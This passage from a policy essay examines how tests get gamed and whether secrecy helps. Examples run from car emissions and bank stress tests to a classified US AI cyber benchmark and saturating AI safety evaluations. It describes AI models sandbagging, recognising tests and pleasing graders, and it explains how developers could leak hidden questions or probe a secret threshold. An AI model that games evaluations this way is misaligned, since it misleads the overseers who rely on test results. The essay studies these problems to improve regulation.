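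For fuel use, the EU kept testing in the laboratory but introduced a longer and more realistic cycle. The gap between official and real-world figures shrank, then began to widen. Among cars in Germany, the ICCT put it at about 8% in 2018 and 14% in 2022. The European Commission later collected readings from fuel meters built into cars registered in 2021. Diesel cars emitted about 18% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and petrol cars about 24% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, mainly because drivers charged them less than was assumed in the test.

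Carmakers' incentives briefly reversed during the switch. The EU planned to set future targets as percentage cuts from a starting point based on the new test, so high initial results would make later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission reported that carmakers were declaring emissions averaging about 4.5% above the measured values. Some had apparently run the test with a depleted battery or the fuel-saving start-stop system switched off. Legislators then based the starting point on measured values instead of declared ones. Inflated official figures make the fuel gap look smaller, so the end of this incentive may explain part of the gap's later growth.

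### Judgment can be gamed too

Companies can also manipulate an assessment that has no fixed test. They can choose a lenient evaluator, give a strict one too little time or access, or publish only the favorable findings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid agencies to rate those bundles, and could take their business to whichever agency offered the best rating. The ratings relied heavily on models and expert judgment, and many turned out to be far too high.

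Suppose a company hires five red teams, each with a 50% chance of finding a serious fault in its model. There is a 97% chance that at least one team will find none. The company could publish that team's report and keep the others confidential, and outsiders would have no way to tell. This is like publishing only the best of many Arena scores, but it is harder to detect because red-team reports have no public record of votes.

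A public test makes it easier for outsiders to catch cheating. The researchers in West Virginia could compare their road measurements with a published limit. Users could compare Maverick's ranking with the model Meta had released, and Singh and colleagues could check for private variants because the Arena let them see so many of its comparisons. But in each case outsiders needed more than the official result, such as a car they could drive or a model they could use. Publishing a test will help outsiders less if regulators don't also give them access to the product.

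Some forms of gaming depend heavily on knowing the test, while others come from the stakes:

| Way of gaming | What a known, fixed test adds | What remains without one |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test material | Exact questions, or a style to imitate | Training on the general subject |
| Keeping the best attempt | Unlimited practice in private | Hiring several evaluators and publishing the kindest report |
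| Under-elicitation | A known threshold to stay below | Weak effort, which outsiders may find harder to spot |
| Evaluation awareness | Familiar questions and formats | Artificial details that give a test away |
| Pleasing the grader | Published rules that a model may learn | Habits from training that carry over to any grader |

The evidence that a known test is easier to game is strongest for training on test material, since developers can't train a model on questions that don't exist yet. It is weakest for grader-pleasing, which Højmark and colleagues found in a model that was still in training.

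Europe's on-road test shows that a regulator can keep the rules and limits public while making each drive less predictable. Engineers know how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, but they can't program the car for one exact sequence of speeds. The lower emissions since 2017 suggest that this helped, though the Volkswagen scandal had also led to closer inspections and a much greater fear of penalties.

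## Does keeping the test secret help?

Europe's road test leaves the details of each drive to chance but publishes everything else. A regulator could hide much more, including the questions, the scoring and the threshold. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when secrecy is a good idea by comparing exams with speed traps. Police who can't watch a whole road can announce where they will be, but drivers then slow down only there. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the fine is large enough and nowhere when it is too small.

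### A hidden test needs a large penalty

Suppose a company's system has 100 weaknesses, and each costs 1 to fix. A regulator has time to check 20 and charges a penalty for every weakness it finds. If the regulator announces which 20 it will check, the company will fix those 20 as long as the penalty is more than 1. If the regulator picks 20 at random and keeps them secret, each weakness has a 20% chance of being checked. Leaving one unfixed then costs the company a fifth of the penalty on average, so it will fix all 100 if the penalty is more than 5 and none if it is less.

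| Penalty per weakness found | Average cost of leaving one, hidden test | Fixed under a hidden test | Fixed under an announced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 20 |

More checks can make up for a small penalty. At a penalty of 4, the hidden test would work if the regulator checked at least 26 weaknesses. Doubts about enforcement reduce the penalty the company expects. If it thinks the regulator will act on only three in ten findings, it will treat a penalty of 10 as an average penalty of 3 and fix nothing.

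By the same arithmetic, partial secrecy can do better than either extreme. With the penalty still at 4, the regulator could announce that its 20 checks will all fall within a list of 60 weaknesses without revealing which 20. Each listed weakness would have a one-in-three chance of being checked, so the average penalty for leaving it unfixed would be 1.33, and the company would fix all 60. In practice, a regulator could publish a test's subjects but keep the questions secret.

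The best choice also depends on who takes the test. Lazear concludes that students who find learning difficult should know the exact requirements, because the possibility of being tested on anything in the syllabus won't motivate them to study. Similarly, a small AI company with two security engineers may do more if a regulator tells it exactly what to fix, while a large company has the resources to prepare for anything.

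### A classified threshold

The United States has chosen an unusually secret test. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

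The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. The public release may come later. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

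In Lazear's terms, a developer trying to avoid the designation would have to remove 100 hacking skills from its model instead of fixing 100 weaknesses. If the developer knew which 20 skills the benchmark tested, it could train away only those and keep the other 80.

Events have suggested that the penalty for a high score can be significant, even though developers can formally decline to take part. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how an export control order shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days that summer. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government had approved. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a critic of the order argues that it has created an involuntary licensing system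 in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications".

So the real penalty may be large enough for a hidden test to influence developers, but nobody outside the government can calculate it. A company that expects a 19-day shutdown will behave differently from one that expects only a request. Officials may not mind this uncertainty, since the order's main purpose is to identify dangerous models, and hidden questions can help with that even if they don't change developers' behavior.

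### The government's reasons for secrecy

A good benchmark of hacking ability might include flaws in real software that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing those would help attackers. Publishing the threshold could also help a foreign intelligence agency, because it might reveal how capable an AI system has to be before the NSA worries about American networks. Keeping the questions secret also keeps them out of training data and makes models less likely to recognize them.

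The government has given its reasons for secrecy in a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on September 1, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

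Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of record. On October 30, officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The officials argued that disclosing classified material could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by early November.

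One of the withheld records is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Seven pages are too few for a whole benchmark, so publishing it probably wouldn't reveal many test questions. It might reveal the threshold, but it may also cover ordinary matters such as deadlines and how companies apply. Officials said they couldn't separate out any part of the records for release. That is hard to believe of a document meant to explain a voluntary program to private companies, though outsiders can't check.

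More than two dozen organizations from the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to release its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A month later, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still pushing for answers.

### When the government's testers stop publishing

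Outsiders have also lost a source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST had been publishing reports on the models it tested. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause the reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In his *CAISI Letter* of June 26, 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about the reported instruction. He argued in a statement that publishing the center's research helps companies that develop models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The center, since renamed CAISSI, had not resumed publishing its research by November, according to an Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). NIST has continued to issue guidance on testing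 methods, including a November draft on human uplift, so the main loss is the results for particular models.

Published results let other people find mistakes. If a classified evaluation under-elicited a model, as Booz Allen's first test of Claude Sonnet 5 did, the government might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless, and only people with security clearances could notice the mistake. If each reader independently had a 5% chance of spotting such an error, ten cleared reviewers would catch it about 40% of the time, and 100 outside readers more than 99% of the time.

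The center's independence matters more when nobody else can see its work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The NSA director must consult Cairncross, among others, before designating a model. A tester who disagreed with a designation might therefore have to raise the objection with someone who had helped make the designation.

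ABC News reports that some people think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. The center could use the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Britain's AISI still publishes evaluations of some American models. However, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says outsiders can't settle whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, outsiders could lose this check too, at least for unreleased models.

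Auditors hired by the AI companies might fill part of the gap. On December 3, the White House and AI companies set deadlines under a separate accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). But the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and auditors who depend on the companies for work can't fully replace a government laboratory that publishes its findings.

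### No notice, no appeal and one agency in charge

A company may spend months and a lot of money training a large model before it knows how capable the model will be. De Mooy argues that the company should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review the model. If the threshold for review is classified, the company can't work this out itself and has to ask the government.

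Developers may be able to work out the threshold by asking repeatedly whether their models meet it. Suppose a developer scores its own models from 0 to 100 on a private hacking test that closely tracks the government's benchmark. It could submit a version that scores near the middle of the possible range, learn from the yes or no which half contains the threshold, and repeat the process with that half. After five answers, it would know the threshold to within about 3 points. The order doesn't limit how often developers can ask, though the framework may.

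A company that releases one model a year would learn much less than one that submits a new version every month. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly objects that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* warned on the day of the first briefing that companies without an invitation could face a complicated choice about whether to join. Showing the rules mainly to large companies is the opposite of what Lazear's model would imply, since small developers probably have the most to gain from knowing the exact requirements. According to Allen, the framework covers models whose developers don't release their code, which might explain why open-source developers weren't a priority.

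A developer also has no clear way to challenge a decision. De Mooy points out that a company can't argue effectively against a decision it doesn't understand, and wants the government to give written reasons and allow appeals to a different authority. Officials could black out the sensitive parts of the reasons. A company might then learn, for example, that its model had taken over a simulated network without help, but not which software flaws the model had exploited. That would be enough for the company to check whether the government had tested the right version of the model.

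The NSA's double role makes the lack of an appeal more serious. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert who could catch errors. If the benchmark overrated a certain kind of model, the same people would have to discover and admit their own mistake.

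Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to rule out. Allen accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The accusation comes from an organization that is suing the government, and it doesn't show that anyone has misused the benchmark. But an official who applied a secret benchmark fairly would have trouble proving it. The same problem led Porter's engineers and accountants to adopt public rules.

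### Publishing the trigger but not the questions

De Mooy accepts that governments may review powerful models before release and that some details should stay classified. She models her proposal on export controls. For decades the United States has published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which its controls apply, but kept its assessment methods secret. Exporters could check whether a product needed approval without learning how the government would examine it.

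Unlike the length of an encryption key, hacking ability is hard to measure. The government could publish a computing threshold instead, but developers could stay just under it, and better algorithms or later training can produce a dangerous model with less computing. De Mooy therefore uses computing to decide which models need closer testing. She also wants the government to say publicly which kinds of capability trigger a designation and how strong the evidence must be.

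Publishing the categories would probably do little to help a developer cheat. Suppose the government announced that it would designate any model able to take over a defended company network without human help. A developer could avoid the designation by making its model worse at attacking networks in general, which would also reduce the danger. To cheat, it would need to know which networks and flaws the test used. Publishing the category but keeping those details secret is like announcing a list of 60 weaknesses without revealing which 20 the regulator will check.

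Publishing an exact cutoff score would be riskier than publishing a description of the capability, since a developer could aim just below the cutoff. Hidden questions make that harder because the developer can't be sure how a version will score. But a public description would give honest companies most of the notice they need without giving developers such a precise target.

De Mooy would also limit how long a review can last. When time ran out, the company could release its model unless the government cited a specific legal power to stop it. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and none of these measures would reveal any test questions.

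The Federation of American Scientists suggests keeping the benchmark classified but letting federally funded research centers check it. Centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory already have secure buildings and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. According to De Mooy, about 100 organizations had early access in August, with no public rules for choosing them.

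These research centers don't depend on AI developers for money, which makes them better placed than auditors hired by the companies. But they depend on the government, and the ones the federation names have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch a technical error in the benchmark, but might hesitate to accuse an important customer of favoritism. The extra check would also take time, which matters if the government has only 30 days.

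Congress could replace the order with a law. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
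| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR and FRONTIER would separate the people who run the tests from the agency that acts on the results, which would address part of the federation's objection. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed, so the current arrangement would stay in place for a while even if the vote came quickly.

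### Blind data

NIST uses a milder form of secrecy in its AI Technology Evaluation program, introduced in July 2026. The program tests models on blind data, which the developers haven't seen. In principle, an evaluator can keep the data hidden and still publish the test's subject, scoring rule and results, so outsiders can judge whether the test makes sense.

Secret test questions don't stay secret forever. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to read the questions in its logs. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 questions and tests each model on 200 chosen at random. A company could see about 41% of the questions after submitting five models, and about 65% after ten. The evaluator can slow this down by testing on its own computers or by making the company switch off its logs, which the European Commission can do. Otherwise, it has to keep paying experts to write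 new questions.

A classified benchmark has the same problem, and its questions are harder to replace. Only people with clearances can write or review them, and few of those people also know how to design a good AI evaluation.

### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators have had a similar argument for years. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a hypothetical recession scenario and uses its own models to estimate how much every large bank would lose in it. The results help determine how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank must have. For most of the program's history, the Fed published the scenario and each bank's results but kept many details of its models secret. It feared that banks would buy assets whose risks the models underestimated, and that they would copy the models instead of studying their own risks.

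The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), show that secrecy can discourage useful investment as well as gaming. Suppose a bank could earn 2 from a loan that would be good for the economy, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the Fed's secret model would judge the loan too risky and the bank would fail the test. If failing costs the bank 5, the expected loss is 1.5 and the bank makes the loan. If failing costs 20, the expected loss is 6 and it refuses. A bank that knew the model could make the good loans that pass, but it could also make bad loans that the model wrongly accepts.

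Leitner and Williams find that secrecy is the wrong choice if the regulator can adjust the pass mark and is uncertain enough about the bank. When failing a bank would also harm society, secrecy can be wrong if the bank itself would lose either very little or a great deal by failing the test. Lazear's example leads to a different conclusion for very high penalties because it assumes every fix is worth making.

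That assumption doesn't hold for hacking skills. A model that can find software flaws can help an attacker break in, but it can also help the owner fix the flaws first. A developer that feared a long shutdown and didn't know the threshold might remove skills that defenders need, or hold back a model that would have been safe to release. So a large, unpredictable penalty could make developers more afraid of a secret test without making the test more useful.

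The Fed has since moved toward disclosure. In December 2024 it announced plans to let the public comment on its models, and banking groups sued it the next day for setting requirements without proper public comment. In October 2025 it proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on each year's scenario before using it. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the change and warned that it would weaken the tests.

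Banks had a strong reason to fight for publication because they were all subject to models that none of them could read in full. Large AI companies have less reason to do so because they have already seen the framework that their smaller competitors are asking for.

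## How quickly do fixed tests go out of date?

Models can saturate a test by getting better at the real task, even if its questions stay secret. A test can also go out of date because its questions leak or because the danger itself changes. For example, RAND's hacking trial measured how much AI helps a person, but within months an agent could complete the same challenges almost alone.

A regulator can replace leaked questions with new ones of the same difficulty, but a saturated test needs harder ones. If the danger has changed, new questions of the old kind will measure the wrong thing however hard they are.

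### From 8% to 74% in 22 months

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 2,500 questions meant to be the final closed-ended academic test of its kind. When it was released in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an average gain of three percentage points a month.

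The two scores aren't strictly comparable. The models in the 2025 paper had no tools, and Anthropic ran the later test itself. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, also warns that a different grading model or prompt can change the marks on borderline answers.

Tools probably don't explain most of the rise, though. The exam's makers have issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists as a test without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026 (78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions), although removing faulty questions may have raised the score. At three points a month, the top score would pass 90% in about eight months, but progress may slow near the top.

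The highest realistic score on the original exam may also be below 100%. If 16% of all its reference answers were wrong, as in the sample of physics questions that reviewers checked, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%.

Other benchmarks go out of date quickly too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the statistical error in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error.

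The count of 29 is rough because the labels depend heavily on how the index adjusts for test size. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated each test as if it had the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the top model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. Counting the 400 questions as 20 gives an index of 0.84, which they label high, while counting all 400 gives 0.03, which they label low. When they changed this adjustment, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only about a fifth kept the same label.

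Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. The difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the 43% figure is worrying for a regulator who needs two years to write a rule. Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping questions private slows saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a large effect.

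### Tests that could no longer rule danger out

Anthropic divides its tests of dangerous capabilities into two kinds. A low score on a "rule-out" test shows that a model probably lacks an ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. A "rule-in" test sets a higher bar and looks for positive evidence of danger. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, reported that confidently ruling out the next thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". Three months later, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that its automated tests for the next biological threshold were largely saturated and that all its hacking tests were saturated.

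Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a set of security challenges, when it had 30 tries at each. Allowing 30 tries is a sensible way to look for danger because an attacker can usually try again, though the result doesn't show that the model is reliable. The model scored 66% on another test, CyberGym, with a single try at each task. That score leaves room to compare models, so a test can lose its value for ruling out danger while it can still be used to rank models.

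Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so saturation triggered no new duty. The company said it would invest in harder tests and more monitoring. By September it was reporting results on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on these than Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. Anthropic also widened the safety margin on its misuse filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

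For biology, it relied instead on human trials and experts. In one trial of Opus 4.6, people with the model did about twice as well on creative biology planning tasks as people without it, but experts didn't broadly judge any single plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. In another trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to participants than Opus 4.5, although it had done better on the automated biology tests.

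Anthropic also tests whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 exceeded most benchmark thresholds for this, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Even if 17% of comparable employees disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The blogger thezvi supported the release in *Claude Opus 4.6* but complained of "relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions", while calling other companies' systems worse.

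Anthropic had already made itself less dependent on this judgment by promising to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system was dangerous enough to need them.

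Later assessments relied on comparisons between models. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5. This is a reasonable way to save effort on a weaker model, but it can't show that the stronger model was safe, and it doesn't work for a model that is more capable than all earlier ones.

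Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, and kept the safeguards it had used for the previous version. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5, partly because that model still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold (*System Card*, 2026).

In February, the threshold concerned whether a model could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources, but by September it concerned whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this threshold among those the company had recently updated. The new definition may describe the danger better, but "below the threshold" meant something different in September than it did in February.

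### What saturation does to a rule

Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and every dangerous model exceeds the limit on a rule-out test. At first, 18 of the 90 harmless models exceed it too. The test clears 72 models and leaves 28 for experts to examine. After two years of progress, 81 of the 90 harmless models exceed the limit. The test now clears only nine and leaves 91, so it saves the experts very little work.

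If the law automatically restricts every model that scores above a fixed limit on a danger test, it will end up restricting nearly all of them as models improve. A pass mark for safe behavior, like China's, restricts nobody once every model can reach it. Companies will complain about an outdated danger test but have little reason to mention an outdated safety test, so a regulator should check safety tests more often.

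Regulators can also write into a rule what happens when a test saturates. The rule could require a human trial or an expert panel once most new models exceed the limit, with stricter safeguards until the results arrive. A trial or panel would be slower and less predictable than a score, but companies would at least know which procedure to expect.

### Standards take about as long as a hard test lasts

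| Process | Began | Ended | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, from publication to its replacement in a leading index | January 2025 | October 2026 | 21 |
| China's chatbot tests, from technical document to national standard in force | February 2024 | November 2025 | 21 |
| EU standards for high-risk AI, from official request to first draft for public comment | May 2023 | October 2025 | 29 |
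| EU code of practice, from first meeting to publication | September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 |

If officials had started turning Humanity's Last Exam into a standard when it first appeared, working at China's pace, the standard would have taken effect the same month that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped the exam from its main index. Academic publishing is not much quicker, as the exam's peer-reviewed paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in Nature a year after the first version.

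China's monthly question updates avoid part of this problem, but the pass marks and the list of 31 risks stay the same until someone revises the standard.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish their standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, only reached public comment six months later. These standards cover uses such as hiring software, not tests of frontier models, and a standard for management procedures should go out of date more slowly than a set of test questions. The EU's code was much quicker to write, probably in part because nobody had to agree on test questions for it.

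### Counting operations instead

A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the clearest test. A developer can estimate this number before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did President Biden's executive order before its repeal.

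A model can't lower its training-compute total by recognizing a test, but the total becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 operations to reach in August 2024, when the EU's AI Act entered into force, would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. Halving times from 5 to 14 months are plausible, so the reduction over two years could be from threefold to 28-fold.

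Computing used after training matters too. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. Both settings use the same trained model, so a limit on training compute would treat them alike. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the benefit with far less computing.

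This supports De Mooy's proposal to use computing power to decide which models need closer testing. Regularly lowering the threshold would account for better methods, but it would also cover more developers who are far from the frontier.

### Keeping a test useful

The simplest remedy is to replace the questions on a schedule, but this conflicts with the regulator's wish for stable comparisons. Artificial Analysis faced a similar conflict when it delayed updates to keep its index stable during several major launches. In September 2026 it decided it couldn't wait any longer and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, because models had saturated it. The following month it replaced or revised much of the rest of the index.

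The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, then grew from 3 points to 12. Much of that change probably came from the new tests, though the two figures alone could suggest that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

Removing easy questions can have this effect by itself. In its new index, Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 physics questions in a test called CritPt, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both got the other 30 right, they would score 84% and 78% on the full test, a gap of 6 points. The smaller set separates the leading models better, but scores on it can't be compared with scores on the full test.

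Test makers can preserve comparisons better by writing a large set of questions at the start, dividing it at random and keeping part of it in reserve. If models score 95% on the public questions but only 70% on the reserve, the public ones have probably leaked. If they score 95% on both, the test is saturated. The reserve questions are about as hard as the public ones, so they can reveal saturation but not fix it. Test makers also have to pay for them years before anyone uses them.

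Stricter marking can extend a test's life without new questions. Kelly and colleagues did this by requiring models to answer every variant of an easy question correctly on every attempt. To compare new models with old ones, a regulator would have to keep all the old answers or rerun the old models, but some companies withdraw models after a year or two.

Statistics can help compare results from different versions of a test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all possible similar questions. A regulator who plans to change the questions needs the second figure, which is less certain. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 93.2%. With 198 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points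 as an estimate of this broader accuracy, so the 1.9-point difference is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 would do better on a new set of similar questions.

Their method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

log(chance right / chance wrong) = ability − difficulty

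Exam boards have long used methods like this to link old and new questions, though NIST's guide doesn't propose that use. Suppose an old model gets 80% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones. On the logarithmic scale, the new questions are harder by 1.39. If a new model gets 70% on the new questions, adding 1.39 to its result on that scale gives an estimated score of about 90% on the old ones. The regulator can then compare both models on one scale, even if the new model never took the old test.

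The result depends on the old score being accurate. If leaked questions had raised that score from 70% to 80%, the correct estimate for the new model would have been about 84%. The simple version also assumes that the same questions are hard for every model. A model that is unusually good at chemistry could score higher or lower just because the new test has a different mix of subjects.

Experts can't reliably make a new version of a test as hard as the old one by judgment alone. In tests of 22 models, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard GPQA Diamond's writers thought a question was and how hard it was for the models. To compare the two versions' difficulty, somebody has to run the same models on both, which is cheap if those models are still available.

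A law can also name a body to make or recommend these changes. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Commission can therefore act faster, while Californian companies get more warning. In either case, comparing the number of regulated models before and after a change would mix real growth with the effect of the new definition.

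Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage when to revise or retire a benchmark. That would make it harder for officials to keep a useless test because it was familiar, or to drop a good one because an important company had failed it.

Frequent test updates can introduce mistakes of their own. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. It didn't think this had created a significant risk, but warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

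### Do red-team findings last longer?

A particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards may stop working within days, because the developer can block it. But the discovery that a type of attack works can stay useful for years, because the next red team can start from it. A report that experts found nothing dangerous goes out of date about as fast as a benchmark score, since it applies only to the model they tested and the techniques they knew.

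When a model solves a problem, expert red-teamers can move on to a harder one without waiting for a new edition of the test. But this makes results harder to compare, because two reports a year apart may describe completely different searches. Red-teaming could also reach a limit if models start producing plans that even specialists can't judge.

Slow human evaluations can be out of date before the model is released. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials for Opus 4.6 on an earlier version of the model because these took longer than the automated tests. It then used automated scores to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one. But many of the automated biology tests were already saturated, and two versions can get the same near-perfect score while differing on harder tasks. Even a developer that relies on experts for its final judgment therefore needs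 some fixed tests that its models have not saturated.
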